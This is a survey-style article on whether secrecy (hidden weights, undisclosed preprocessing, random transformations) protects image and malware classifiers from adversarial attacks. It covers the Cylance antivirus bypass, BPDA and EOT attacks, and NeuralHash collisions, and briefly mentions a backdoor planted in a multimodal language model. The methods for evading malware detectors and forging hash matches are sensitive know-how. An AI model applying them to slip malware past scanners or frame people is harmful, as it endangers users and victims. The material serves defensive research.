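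At a thousand queries a second, the last two attacks would take about two months and more than three years, respectively, even though the networks are tiny. The attacks also need favorable conditions. Ito and colleagues assume that the target accepts any numbers as input, not just valid pixel values, and that it calculates with high precision. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that such attacks typically need 64-bit arithmetic and small or simple networks, so they don't apply to the larger, 16-bit convolutional models it studies. Depth is also an obstacle. Even with access to gradients and internal activations, the attacker in *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) recovered none of the neurons in the deepest hidden layer of the largest artificial ReLU network tested.

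For now, a company that runs a large model on its own server and returns only labels faces little risk of exact extraction. But an attacker doesn't need the exact weights to make adversarial examples. Biswas and colleagues explain that a copy can match a model's predictions without having the same weights. Such a copy is enough for this attacker, and the trackpad digits showed that even a less exact match can work. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, notes that an attacker can also study the copy offline and prepare further attacks without facing the original's access controls and usage limits.

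### Taking the model out of the product

An attacker doesn't need queries if the model is already on their phone or laptop. Running a model on the device is fast and keeps the user's data private, but it requires storing the weights there. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), a large study of Android apps, found that 41 percent of the apps with machine learning models did not protect them at all, so anyone could copy the model out of the installation package. The researchers also used fairly simple techniques to extract models from 66 percent of the protected apps they tried. An app that encrypts its model has to decrypt it before using it, and someone who controls the phone can then copy it from memory.

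The antivirus program Cylance shows what an attacker can do with a model obtained in this way. Cylance used a neural network to score programs from −1000, for the most malicious, to +1000, for the most harmless. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (July 2019) describes how two researchers at the Australian security company, who said they were not experts in AI, defeated it. The model came with the product as an encrypted file, and the key was in the product's code, which Cylance had deliberately made hard to read. The researchers didn't need the key at first, because they could write a small program that passed the encrypted file to Cylance's own scoring function. This gave them a private copy of the detector that they could query as often as they liked.

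They followed the calculation and learned that the detector reduced each program to 7,000 numbers, many of which depended on the pieces of text in the file. They also found a short list of trusted programs that the company had apparently added to correct mistakes. One was a video game, later revealed to be Rocket League. The researchers bought the game, extracted the text from its main file, and added it to the end of the well-known hacking tool Mimikatz. The tool's score rose from −852 to 999. They then used the decrypted model to cut the added text from about 5 megabytes to 60 kilobytes. When they attached several copies of the shorter text to each of 384 malicious files, 88.54 percent passed as harmless. The added text didn't affect how the files ran.

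Cylance issued a patch three days after the post appeared. The company said the trick had worked about half the time in its own tests. The CERT Coordination Center, which tracks security flaws at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in its official notice, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), that an attacker would need little effort either way. Cylance had removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, strengthened the model, and added checks for tampering. The center expected these changes to stop the published trick, but thought attackers could almost certainly find others using the remaining features. In September, Skylight Cyber reported that the trick still worked on the home edition. Because the detector had no key to change, Cylance had to redesign part of it and get the new version to every customer.

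Reverse engineering a product takes skill and patience. Some companies may have counted on that, but this barrier is probably weakening. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec writes in *The Defensive Stack is Exposed* (2026) that large language models are already useful for reverse engineering the security products that organizations depend on.

### The best case for hidden weights

The attackers described so far are willing to put in some effort. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) study how much a defender can gain by ruling them out. They assume that the defender keeps its weights and training data secret and stops query attacks with ordinary measures such as rate limits and monitoring. The attacker can use any public model for the same task to run a transfer attack, but can't train a model. The researchers chose this attacker because the attack is easy and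 takes few resources, and because secrecy and monitoring don't prevent it.

They treat the contest as a game. The attacker picks a public model and an attack method, and the defender picks a classifier. In a small version with four public models and one method, the defender trains four classifiers, each against attacks from one of the public models, and chooses among them at random with the best possible odds. If both sides play optimally, robust accuracy is 73.0 percent. The defender does much better with a single classifier trained against all four attacks at once, which scored between 90.4 and 96.3 percent against each of them. The training minimizes

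$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big) + \sum_i \pi_i\, L\big(f(x'_i),y\big)\Big],$$

where $x'_i$ is the image as altered by attack $i$, and $\pi_i$ is the weight that the defender gives to that attack. The first term preserves clean accuracy, and the second teaches the classifier to resist the attacks. In ordinary adversarial training, the altered images have to be computed afresh as the classifier changes. Here they come from fixed public models, so the defender can prepare them in advance, and the whole training takes about half as long.

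The finished defense, PubDef, uses only three or four public models. Sitawarin and colleagues found that the way a public model was trained matters most, so they took one from each of several groups: normally trained models, models adversarially trained in different ways, and models trained to cope with blurred or noisy images. They then tested PubDef against all 264 combinations of 24 public models and 11 attack methods. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy against the most successful combination, both in percent. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

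| Collection | Undefended model | Best adversarially trained model | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3 / 0.0 | 85.3 / 68.8 | 96.1 / 88.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5 / 0.0 | 68.8 / 32.8 | 76.2 / 50.8 |
| ImageNet | 80.4 / 0.0 | 63.0 / 36.2 | 78.6 / 63.0 |

These strong results came with almost no loss of clean accuracy on two of the three datasets. PubDef also generalized beyond the attacks it was trained on. On CIFAR-10, the 260 combinations left out of training lowered its robust accuracy by only 1.7 points. Attacks prepared on several public models at once did no better.

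The comparison favors PubDef in one respect, because the adversarially trained models were built to withstand an attacker who has their weights. When Sitawarin and colleagues gave the attacker PubDef's weights, PGD reduced its accuracy to zero. PubDef also fails with secret weights if the limit on queries doesn't hold. After 1,000 queries per image, a query attack that uses confidence scores cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 8.8 percent, compared with 67.3 percent for the adversarially trained model. On CIFAR-100, PubDef's accuracy fell to 0.3 percent. Adding random noise to each query raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack to 79.8 percent but lowered clean accuracy by 7 points, so the defense depends heavily on the noise in that setting.

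The defender also has to anticipate which kinds of public model an attacker will find. When the researchers left the models for blurred and noisy images out of the training, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 88.6 to 56.9 percent, and the most successful attack came from a model in the omitted group. A company could face a similar drop if someone published a new kind of model after it finished training. The researchers also concede that a determined attacker could train a private substitute, perhaps using the target to label the data, as Papernot and colleagues did.

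Sitawarin and colleagues suggest malware detection as a suitable use, because an attacker whose first attempt fails is caught at once. That is true when the detector runs on a company's server, but Cylance's ran on the customer's computer, where researchers from Skylight Cyber could make as many failed attempts as they liked without anyone noticing.

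## Can undisclosed preprocessing protect a classifier?

Most image classifiers accept pictures of only one size, so the software around them crops or shrinks uploaded pictures. It may also compress them or filter out noise. A defender can choose this preprocessing to destroy small adversarial changes and keep the choice secret. This secret is easier to replace than a set of weights, although changing the filter may reduce accuracy unless the defender retrains the network on filtered images.

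### Filtering out the attack

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested five kinds of preprocessing on ImageNet:

- cutting out 30 random windows, enlarging each one, and averaging the network's predictions for them
- reducing each color value to 3 bits, which leaves only eight levels
- JPEG compression
- total variance minimization, which keeps a random half of the pixels and rebuilds the simplest picture consistent with them
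- image quilting, which replaces every small patch of the picture with a similar one from a database of a million patches taken from unaltered photographs

Their gray-box attacker had the network's weights but did not know about the preprocessing. Without preprocessing, the attacks nearly always succeeded. The network correctly classified 40 to 60 percent of the attacked images with random windows and 30 to 40 percent with total variance minimization or quilting. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 76 percent. The researchers then retrained the network on quilted images and tested it on the same attacked images, which they had prepared against the original network. The retrained network withstood 80 to 90 percent of the attacks, but its accuracy on ordinary images was only about 70 percent.

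Guo and colleagues criticized other defenses for violating Kerckhoffs's principle, since an attacker can adapt to them, and wanted their own to work against an attacker who knew about it. But none of their attackers used knowledge of the preprocessing. They expected quilting and total variance minimization to resist attackers who did, because both methods involve random choices and abrupt jumps that make gradients hard to compute.

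### Attacking through the filter

Many filters hide the gradient that projected gradient descent (PGD) needs. For example, a filter that rounds every value to the nearest multiple of 10 turns 101, 102 and 103 into 100. A tiny change to any of these values has no effect on the filter's output, so the gradient is zero.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, got around this problem with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). If $g$ is the preprocessing and $f$ the classifier, the system computes $f(g(x))$. The attacker repeats four steps:

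1. Run the current image $x'$ through the real preprocessing to get $g(x')$.
2. Feed $g(x')$ to the classifier and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $g(x')$. This is easy, because the attacker has the weights and the classifier is an ordinary network.
4. Treat that gradient as if it applied to $x'$, and use it for an ordinary PGD step.

In symbols, the attacker assumes that

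$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)),y\big)\Big|_{x=x'} \approx \nabla_z L\big(f(z),y\big)\Big|_{z=g(x')}.$$

This works because preprocessing has to leave the picture recognizable, so $g(x)$ usually resembles $x$. If brightening a pixel after filtering would hurt the classifier, brightening it before filtering usually will too. In the rounding example, raising 102 to 103 leaves the output at 100, but raising it to 106 changes the output to 110. Over a wider range, the output rises by an average of one per unit of input, which is the slope the attacker assumes. The attack's individual steps are often slightly wrong, so it may need more of them.

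If the preprocessing output looks nothing like the input, the attacker needs a different approximation. Thermometer encoding, for example, writes a brightness of 0.66 as 1111110000, with a 1 for each tenth that the brightness exceeds. Each digit jumps from 0 to 1 as the brightness rises, and Athalye and colleagues replaced these jumps with smooth ramps when calculating the gradient. Their attack reduced the encoded network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero, compared with 50 percent under an earlier attack.

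They also attacked all five of Guo and colleagues' transformations, averaging gradients over many runs when the preprocessing was random. The best of these defenses had kept accuracy above 60 percent. Under the new attack, accuracy fell to zero at the smallest perturbation budget Guo and colleagues had considered, and the classifier gave every attacked image the wrong label the attacker had chosen. Of nine defenses accepted at the same 2018 conference, seven depended on gradient masking. The researchers broke six of those completely and the seventh partially.

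A more recent experiment shows how misleading a test against an uninformed attacker can be. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, tampered with a component of a language model that accepts images, so that specially altered pictures made it produce a chosen phrase. The attack's success rate fell to zero under JPEG compression at all three quality levels tested, under a reduction to 4 bits per value, and under the two stronger of three blur settings. When the attacker instead optimized through the same operation, using the simple form of BPDA for the bit reduction, success rose to between 82.5 and 93 percent against JPEG compression, at least 97 percent against blur, and 99 percent against the 4-bit reduction. This attacker had unusual advantages, including the tampered component and a perturbation budget of 32/255,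 so the rates may not carry over to ordinary classifiers. But those advantages don't explain the gap between the two attackers, because the uninformed attacker had them too.

### What the attacker loses by not knowing

Secrecy denies the attacker the real preprocessing, which the first step of BPDA requires. When Athalye and colleagues used an approximation in that step too, the attack failed completely against one defense and was many times less effective against another. They also noted that quilting may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how it works. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) considered it promising to stop attackers from computing the real preprocessing, and designed preprocessing that depends on a secret key to do this.

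An attacker without the weights can't use BPDA in any case and may turn to a query attack. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) measured how much hidden preprocessing hinders such an attacker, who sees only the predicted label. They recorded the size of the change needed to fool an ImageNet classifier, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Without preprocessing, the HopSkipJump attack needed an average change of 3.6. The table gives the results with preprocessing.

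| Preprocessing | Attacker doesn't know it | Attacker knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels across | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Shrink from 1,024 to 224 pixels, discarding the other pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Shrink from 1,024 to 224 pixels, blending neighboring pixels | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Reduce values to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |

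The uninformed attacker wastes effort on changes that never reach the classifier. The simplest way of shrinking an image from 1,024 to 224 pixels across keeps only about one pixel in 21, so it discards most of the attacker's changes. In the researchers' tests, the uninformed attack's progress leveled off after about 10,000 queries, and it never caught up with the informed attack.

An informed attacker can avoid the waste when the system crops or shrinks the image. The attacker shrinks the image first and runs an ordinary query attack on the small version, which the system passes to the classifier unchanged. The attacker then calculates the smallest change to the full-size image that will produce the same small version. For JPEG compression and bit reduction, the researchers instead steered the queries toward changes that survive the preprocessing. The informed attacker needed a smaller change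 against these two preprocessors than against the classifier alone, probably because a slight change can push a value across a rounding boundary, and rounding then enlarges the change.

At worst, an attacker who didn't know about the preprocessing had to make a change about seven times as large as on the bare classifier, but this is less protection than it sounds. A distance of 25.5 spread evenly over a color image 1,024 pixels across changes each value by less than 4/255, which many people wouldn't notice. Neural compression is a better example for the defender because it still hindered the query attack after the attacker knew about it.

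### Identifying the step from outside

Sitawarin and colleagues also showed how an attacker can find out which preprocessing a system uses, by guessing and checking:

1. Find two almost identical images that get different labels. Starting from any two images with different labels, the attacker can narrow the difference down to one pixel and one brightness step in about 40 queries. Both images then lie so close to the border between two classes that a slight disturbance will probably change the label of at least one.
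2. Guess the preprocessing, and alter both images in a way that it would erase. If the guess is that the system crops the picture to its central 224 pixels, for example, the attacker scribbles on the margins.
3. Submit the altered images. If the guess is right, the scribbles disappear and the labels can't change. If a label changes, the guess is wrong.
4. Repeat with other alterations until a wrong guess would almost certainly have shown itself, or move on to the next guess.

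The researchers tried this on models hosted by Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, whose published settings let them check most of the answers. Finding the crop took 52 queries on average, and finding a JPEG quality level between 50 and 100 took 70. Finding the resizing method and a size between 200 and 800 pixels took 632, but only about 49 when trying only common combinations. If the system uses several preprocessing steps, the attacker can identify them one at a time. The attacker needs to do this only once and can use the answer for every later image. According to Sitawarin and colleagues' conference poster, identifying a step usually takes fewer queries than making a single adversarial example.

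The search takes little effort because the common resizing options comprise only seven sizes and two methods, which is less than 4 bits of Shannon entropy. Attackers can only confirm a guess that is among the options they try, so an unusual filter would stay hidden for longer, but the defender would then be relying on a secret design rather than a secret key.

The preprocessing may also give the attacker another way to fool the classifier. Shrinking an image can discard most of its pixels, so an attacker who knows the scaling method can hide a different picture in the pixels that remain. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, combined this technique with a query attack on the classifier and found that most existing defenses of the scaling step were ineffective.

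### Apple's second hash

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to find known child abuse images among the photos people upload to iCloud. The plan came to depend partly on an undisclosed processing step. *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (Apple, 2021) described the public part. A phone program called NeuralHash would reduce each photo to a perceptual hash, a short code that should stay the same if someone resizes or compresses the picture. The phone would compare the code with an encrypted database, but the result would be unreadable on the phone. Apple's servers could read an account's matches only after they reached a set number, initially 30. Employees would then look at low-resolution copies before disabling the account and reporting it.

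NeuralHash was part of the phone's operating system, and Apple invited researchers to inspect it. Schneier (2021), in *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, noted that it was already in an earlier release, iOS 14.3. According to *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), someone published a reconstruction that August, and within hours someone else claimed a collision, two different images with the same hash. Struppek and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, later attacked NeuralHash systematically and showed that barely visible changes could give one image the hash of another. An attacker might therefore frame someone by sending them harmless-looking pictures whose hashes match entries in the database.

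Apple replied that the published version was not final and that it had never meant the algorithm to be secret. The news site 9to5Mac reported that the company also pointed to a second, non-public hash on its servers. The servers would apply it once an account passed the threshold, to reject pictures altered to cause false matches. The security blog Educated Guesswork explained that this second hash has to be secret as well as independent of the first, because an attacker who knew both might make an image that matches both.

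The secret second hash would be hard to extract through queries. The server applies it only after 30 matches, and the phone never learns which images matched, so an attacker gets almost no feedback. Apple could also replace the hash function without updating anyone's phone. Child safety organizations would have to compute the new hashes, because Apple doesn't have the abuse images, but that is far less work than changing NeuralHash on every device.

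The second hash does worse as a key because the secret is an algorithm rather than a random number, so Apple would need to design or train another one after a leak. Outsiders also can't test whether images forged against NeuralHash, or against an old version of the second hash, would fool the replacement. If they did, only the human reviewers could prevent a false report against the victim. The second hash also does nothing against people who alter abuse images to avoid detection, because an image that gets past NeuralHash never reaches it. Educated Guesswork observed that the design made no serious attempt to stop evasion, since anyone could avoid the scan by turning off iCloud photo uploads.

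Hiding this step means users can check less of the system. Apple had said that people would not need to trust the company because researchers could inspect the software on the phone, but researchers can't inspect a secret program on a server. Still, the second hash can only clear an account that NeuralHash has flagged, so an error in it can't put a new account under suspicion.

Apple withdrew the plan after criticism over privacy and security, but left NeuralHash on its devices. PhotoDNA, which hundreds of technology companies use to find abuse images, suggests that a secret hash can leak even if nobody extracts it through queries. Microsoft has never published the algorithm, but leaked code lets anyone compute its hashes. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026), used that code to find unaltered, clearly different pictures with very similar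 hashes after about 25,000 to 131,000 evaluations. They also found exact NeuralHash collisions between photographs of different faces after about 65,000 evaluations, whereas an ideal hash of the same length would require about 280 trillion. Their method needs only the hashes, and Apple reproduced all their NeuralHash results. Keeping an algorithm secret can't prevent such matches from occurring by accident.

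## Does fresh randomness work as a secret key?

A defender can publish all of the preprocessing code and still prevent the attacker from knowing the settings in advance, by having the system choose them at random for each image. For example, a content filter might enlarge every upload by a random amount. The attacker can know the range of amounts but not which one the filter will use, because the filter chooses it only after the image arrives.

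Unlike a key the defender keeps for the life of the model, a fresh random draw is useless to anyone once the system has used it. Carlini and colleagues accept that this kind of secret is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle.

But the attacker may not need to know the draw. The classifier has to work for nearly every draw to stay accurate, so the attacker can look for a single altered image that it misclassifies under nearly all of them.

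### Averaging over the draws

Projected gradient descent (PGD) assumes that the classifier is one fixed function. If the attacker computes all the gradients with one particular random draw, the resulting image may fool that draw and no other. In 2017 Anish Athalye and three colleagues introduced a way around this called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Write $T$ for the public distribution of transformations and $t$ for a single draw from it. The attacker maximizes the average loss over all draws:

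$$\max_{x' :\ \mathcal{D}(x,\,x')\ \le\ \epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[L\big(f(t(x')),\,y\big)\Big]$$

PGD needs the gradient of this average. Since $T$ doesn't depend on the image, the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, and the attacker can estimate it from $n$ samples:

$$\nabla_{x'}\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[L\big(f(t(x')),y\big)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\nabla_{x'}L\big(f(t(x')),y\big)\Big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_{x'}L\big(f(t_i(x')),y\big)$$

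At each step, the attacker draws $n$ new transformations on a private copy of the system, computes a gradient through each, and adjusts the image using the average gradient. If a transformation has no usable gradient, the attacker uses BPDA to approximate one.

Suppose that brightening a certain pixel raises the loss in 60 percent of draws and lowers it by the same amount in the other 40 percent. An attacker who looks at one draw moves the pixel in the right direction 60 percent of the time. Averaging 25 draws gives the right direction about 85 percent of the time, and averaging 101 draws about 98 percent. The hidden draw therefore acts as noise in the attacker's estimate, which more computation can reduce.

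### Random resizing and padding

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) proposed a simple randomized defense. It enlarges a picture 299 pixels across to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a black frame 331 pixels across. This gives 12,528 possible patterns, so the hidden choice has less than 14 bits of Shannon entropy. The defense needs no retraining, and it lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points on the four ImageNet classifiers tested. Combined with an adversarially trained model, it came second among 107 entries in a 2017 defense competition.

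The researchers recognized that the strongest attacker would consider every pattern, but called this "computationally impossible" and tested weaker attackers. One of these attacked 21 fixed patterns at once. Against the better of two multi-step attacks of this kind, the standard classifier Inception-v3 classified 62.9 percent of the images correctly. A cruder single-step attack lowered this to 32.8 percent.

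Another experiment suggests why the multi-step attacks did so poorly. The researchers reduced the choice to four positions that differed by one pixel, and built images to fool the classifier in three of them. In the fourth, Inception-v3 still classified 70 to 97 percent of the images correctly. These attacks search for the smallest change that works, so they leave the image barely across the border between two classes, and a one-pixel shift can move it back.

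Athalye and colleagues used EOT to attack the same defense with a budget of 8/255, and accuracy fell from 32.8 percent to zero. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong in all ten draws.

Their attack used 1,000 steps with 30 samples each, or 30,000 gradients per image, which was far more than necessary. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) turned off the averaging and used one fresh draw per step. They broke random resizing and padding every time with 200 gradients. The same approach succeeded at least 96 percent of the time against four other randomized defenses that earlier researchers had broken with EOT. Because PGD takes many small steps, errors from individual draws largely cancel out. Averaging at each step helped only when the defense was much more random. Against heavy noise, 100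 steps with ten samples each forced the attacker's chosen label on 40.3 percent of images, compared with 34.8 percent for 1,000 single-sample steps.

### More transformations

Defenders responded by adding more randomness. In 2019 Edward Raff and colleagues proposed the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT). *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes BaRT as having ten groups of transformations, including swirling, zooming, added noise, color changes and JPEG compression. For each image, BaRT randomly picks which transformations to apply, their order and their settings. Raff and colleagues tested BaRT against an attacker who combined EOT with BPDA, and reported a robust accuracy 24 times that of earlier defenses.

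The defense remained unbroken for about three years. The original code and weights were not public, so Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner built their own copy for *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022). They tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. All their attacks averaged over random draws but computed the gradients in different ways. The table gives the copy's accuracy in percent.

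| How the attacker handled the transformations | All 26 transformations | Only the 21 with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1 | 87.4 |
| BPDA with trained stand-ins, as in the original test | 52.3 | 65.3 |
| BPDA in its simplest form, which treats each transformation as if it changed nothing | 36.5 | 41.3 |
| Exact gradients wherever they exist | 25.2 | 26.1 |

The original test used small neural networks as stand-ins for the transformations. Each output pixel in such a network depends only on input pixels at most 11 places away. Cropping and enlarging a 224-pixel-wide picture can move a pixel much farther than that, so the network could not approximate this transformation well. Ignoring the transformations gave better gradients. An evaluation can therefore use both EOT and BPDA, the standard tools against such defenses, and still overstate robustness by a wide margin.

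Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to make random transformations as robust as possible. They assembled 33 transformations, all with exact gradients, and searched automatically for the most robust settings. On Imagenette, the tuned defense was 89.0 percent accurate on clean images and 70.8 percent accurate under ordinary EOT, which many papers would have reported as a success. A better attack reduced its accuracy to 6.3 percent.

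The new attack differed from ordinary EOT in three ways, each of which reduced the noise in the gradients or coped better with it. It averaged the classifier's raw scores over the draws before computing the loss, relied more on the parts of the network whose gradients varied least, and combined each step's gradient with those from earlier steps. No single change was enough, and with only the last one, accuracy fell only to 23 percent. The attack also needed more than a thousand steps to reach its full strength. The hidden draws had made adversarial images harder for the evaluators to find but did little to remove them.

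An adversarially trained deterministic classifier did better, scoring 78.3 percent accuracy on clean Imagenette pictures and 37.1 percent under attack. Adding adversarial training to the tuned random defense raised its robust accuracy only from 6.3 to 8.7 percent, probably because time limited the attack used in training to 50 steps. On CIFAR-10, the combination reached 41.3 percent robust accuracy, below the 45.3 and 46.9 percent of two deterministic models.

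### Why training undoes the protection

Heavy random transformations hinder the attacker, but they also make an ordinary classifier less accurate. Defenders therefore train the classifier on transformed images until it gives the same answer whichever transformation is drawn. Gao and colleagues argue that this training removes the protection, because if the answer no longer depends on the draw, attacking the randomized system is the same as attacking the classifier without the transformations.

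They prove this for a simple case. Each input is a single number $x$ from one of two equally common classes. The mean of $x$ is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the standard deviation is 1 for both. The classifier predicts the class from the sign of $x$, and the attacker can shift $x$ by up to $\epsilon$. The defense adds random noise with a mean of 1 before the classifier sees the number. Before retraining, this noise causes many errors, especially on the negative class. Retraining in effect subtracts the mean of the noise, and a majority vote over many draws removes the remaining effect of the noise. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ and a noise standard deviation of 1, their formulas give the following percentages.

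| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1 | 69.1 | 82.2 |
| Noise added | 71.1 | 60.9 | 85.7 |
| Noise added, classifier retrained | 76.0 | 63.8 | 83.9 |
| Noise added, classifier retrained, many draws vote | 84.1 | 69.1 | 82.2 |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, where the noise seems to help until retraining and voting remove the benefit. But the middle column shows that the noise never raises the number of correct answers under attack. It only makes the classifier get some images wrong before the attack, which leaves fewer correct answers for the attacker to change. Attack success rates can easily hide this because they leave out images the classifier already gets wrong.

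Real classifiers behaved similarly. The researchers applied up to six BaRT transformations to Imagenette images. Before retraining, the defense stopped many attacks but considerably lowered clean accuracy. Retraining raised clean accuracy above 90 percent, but the attack then succeeded nearly every time.

The argument assumes an attacker who knows the distribution and can compute gradients. Gao and colleagues accept that randomness hinders an attacker who has to learn from a limited number of queries to the live system, since the answers are noisy. This fits the result for PubDef, the classifier with secret weights, where noise on each query provided most of the protection against a query attack. Even so, an attacker may be able to identify the preprocessing from outside the system and then do the averaging on a private copy.

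### Attackers who try again

Fresh draws also create a weakness that a fixed system doesn't have. If an altered image fools the classifier with probability $p$ on each submission, and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.1$, the chance of getting through at least once in 20 tries is about 88 percent. The attacker doesn't have to improve the image between tries or learn anything except whether it got through.

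Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the nag factor, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. They compare a randomized classifier with a copy that makes one random draw and keeps it. Suppose an attacker has 100 images, each of which fools the classifier on a tenth of its random draws. The fixed copy will let through about 10 and block the rest, however often the attacker resubmits them. The randomized classifier will let through about 10 on the first attempt, but by the twentieth about 88 will have succeeded at least once. An ordinary test submits each image only once, so it gives both systems the same score.

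A test of this on CIFAR-10 used a defense that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. As the number of tries grew, the version with fresh noise did worse than the one with fixed noise, even with 100 copies per vote. Voting makes the answer more stable, but it can still put an image near the border between two classes in either class.

How much this matters depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. A spammer can send the same picture from a thousand accounts, though a single success may be worth little. Someone trying to get one malicious file past a company's scanner needs only one success, but the first failure may raise an alarm.

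Lucas and colleagues also tested whether such defenses work because they draw fresh randomness. They fixed the noise in three defenses and used PGD to attack both the fixed and the original versions. For two of the defenses, the results were nearly the same. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes too. It kept 88 percent robust accuracy with fresh noise, 83 percent when it alternated between two fixed noise patterns, and 67 percent with only one. Most of its robustness therefore comes from the cleaning step. Some of the 21-point gap between fresh noise and a single fixed pattern may reflect a weaker attack, because PGD works less well against a function that changes at every step. The researchers advise defenders to avoid randomness where they can, and to test a fixed version of any defense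 that uses it.

### Four filters with conflicting gradients

EOT works because the gradients for different random draws have something in common. In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) try to remove this common part. They put four small filters in front of an existing classifier, and the system picks one at random for each query. Training keeps the classifier accurate behind every filter and penalizes any two filters whose gradients point along the same line. The attacker should then be averaging gradients that conflict.

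On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the four classifiers Guesmi and Shafique tested kept 54 to 64 percent robust accuracy under PGD with BPDA and EOT. The classifiers' clean accuracy was 80 to 85 percent. BaRT's robust accuracy in the same test was 5 to 11 percent. Guesmi and Shafique also checked for gradient masking and found that the gradients were neither vanishing nor erratic.

Combining BPDA with EOT makes the test easier here than using EOT alone, because the filters have exact gradients and BPDA replaces them with an approximation, as it did in the original test of BaRT. Using EOT alone, the researchers measured 48 to 57 percent.

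Even that figure depends on an attacker who took five random samples per step. The researchers varied this number for one of the classifiers, with these results:

| Perturbation budget | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 57.6 | 44.4 | 38.6 |
| 8/255 | 37.5 | 24.8 | 18.5 |

Robust accuracy was still falling at 20 samples, and every attack stopped after 40 steps, whereas the attack on the tuned random transformations had needed more than a thousand. Random sampling is also an odd choice when there are only four filters, because five random picks miss at least one of them about three times out of four. An attacker could instead average the gradients through all four, which would take less computation than five samples and give the exact average.

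An attacker who can retry needs to fool only one of the four filters. An image that reliably fools one filter has a 94 percent chance of being processed by it at least once in ten submissions. Training the filters to disagree doesn't prevent this, since the attacker can ignore the other three. DRIFT may well make classifiers somewhat harder to attack, but its hidden choice has only two bits of randomness, and the published tests don't establish how much robustness would remain against a determined attacker.

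### A guarantee that doesn't rely on a hidden draw

The noisy majority vote that Lucas and colleagues tested is called randomized smoothing. It uses fresh randomness for a different purpose. Given any classifier $f$, the smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ would choose most often if someone added random noise to the image:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ \Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

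The noise $\eta$ changes every pixel value independently, following a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_A$ be the leading class's share of the vote and $p_B$ the runner-up's. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that no change smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the winner. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on the bell curve, and $R$ limits the total change to the image (the root of the summed squares), not the change to each pixel value. When an attacker alters the image slightly, the cloud of noisy copies moves slightly too. The new cloud overlaps the old one so much that the vote can shift only by a limited amount.

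If $\sigma$ is 0.25 and the vote splits 90 to 10, the radius is 0.32 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over a small CIFAR-10 picture, shifts each value by about 1.5 brightness steps out of 255.

The formula does not depend on what the attacker knows, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker has the classifier, the noise level and the exact vote shares. The defender needs random draws only to estimate the shares, as in an opinion poll. The defender uses a small sample to find the leading class and a much larger one to set a conservative lower bound on $p_A$. Certifying a radius of $4\sigma$ with 99.9 percent confidence takes about 100,000 runs of the classifier, according to *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023).

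The poll does require something like secrecy, because the attacker must not be able to tailor the image to the sample. Lucas and colleagues point out that the certificate no longer holds if the defender reuses the same noise and the attacker knows that noise, although in their experiments this knowledge gained the attacker almost nothing once the vote included at least five noisy copies. A defender can meet the requirement by drawing the noise after the image arrives, so there is nothing to store or protect beforehand.

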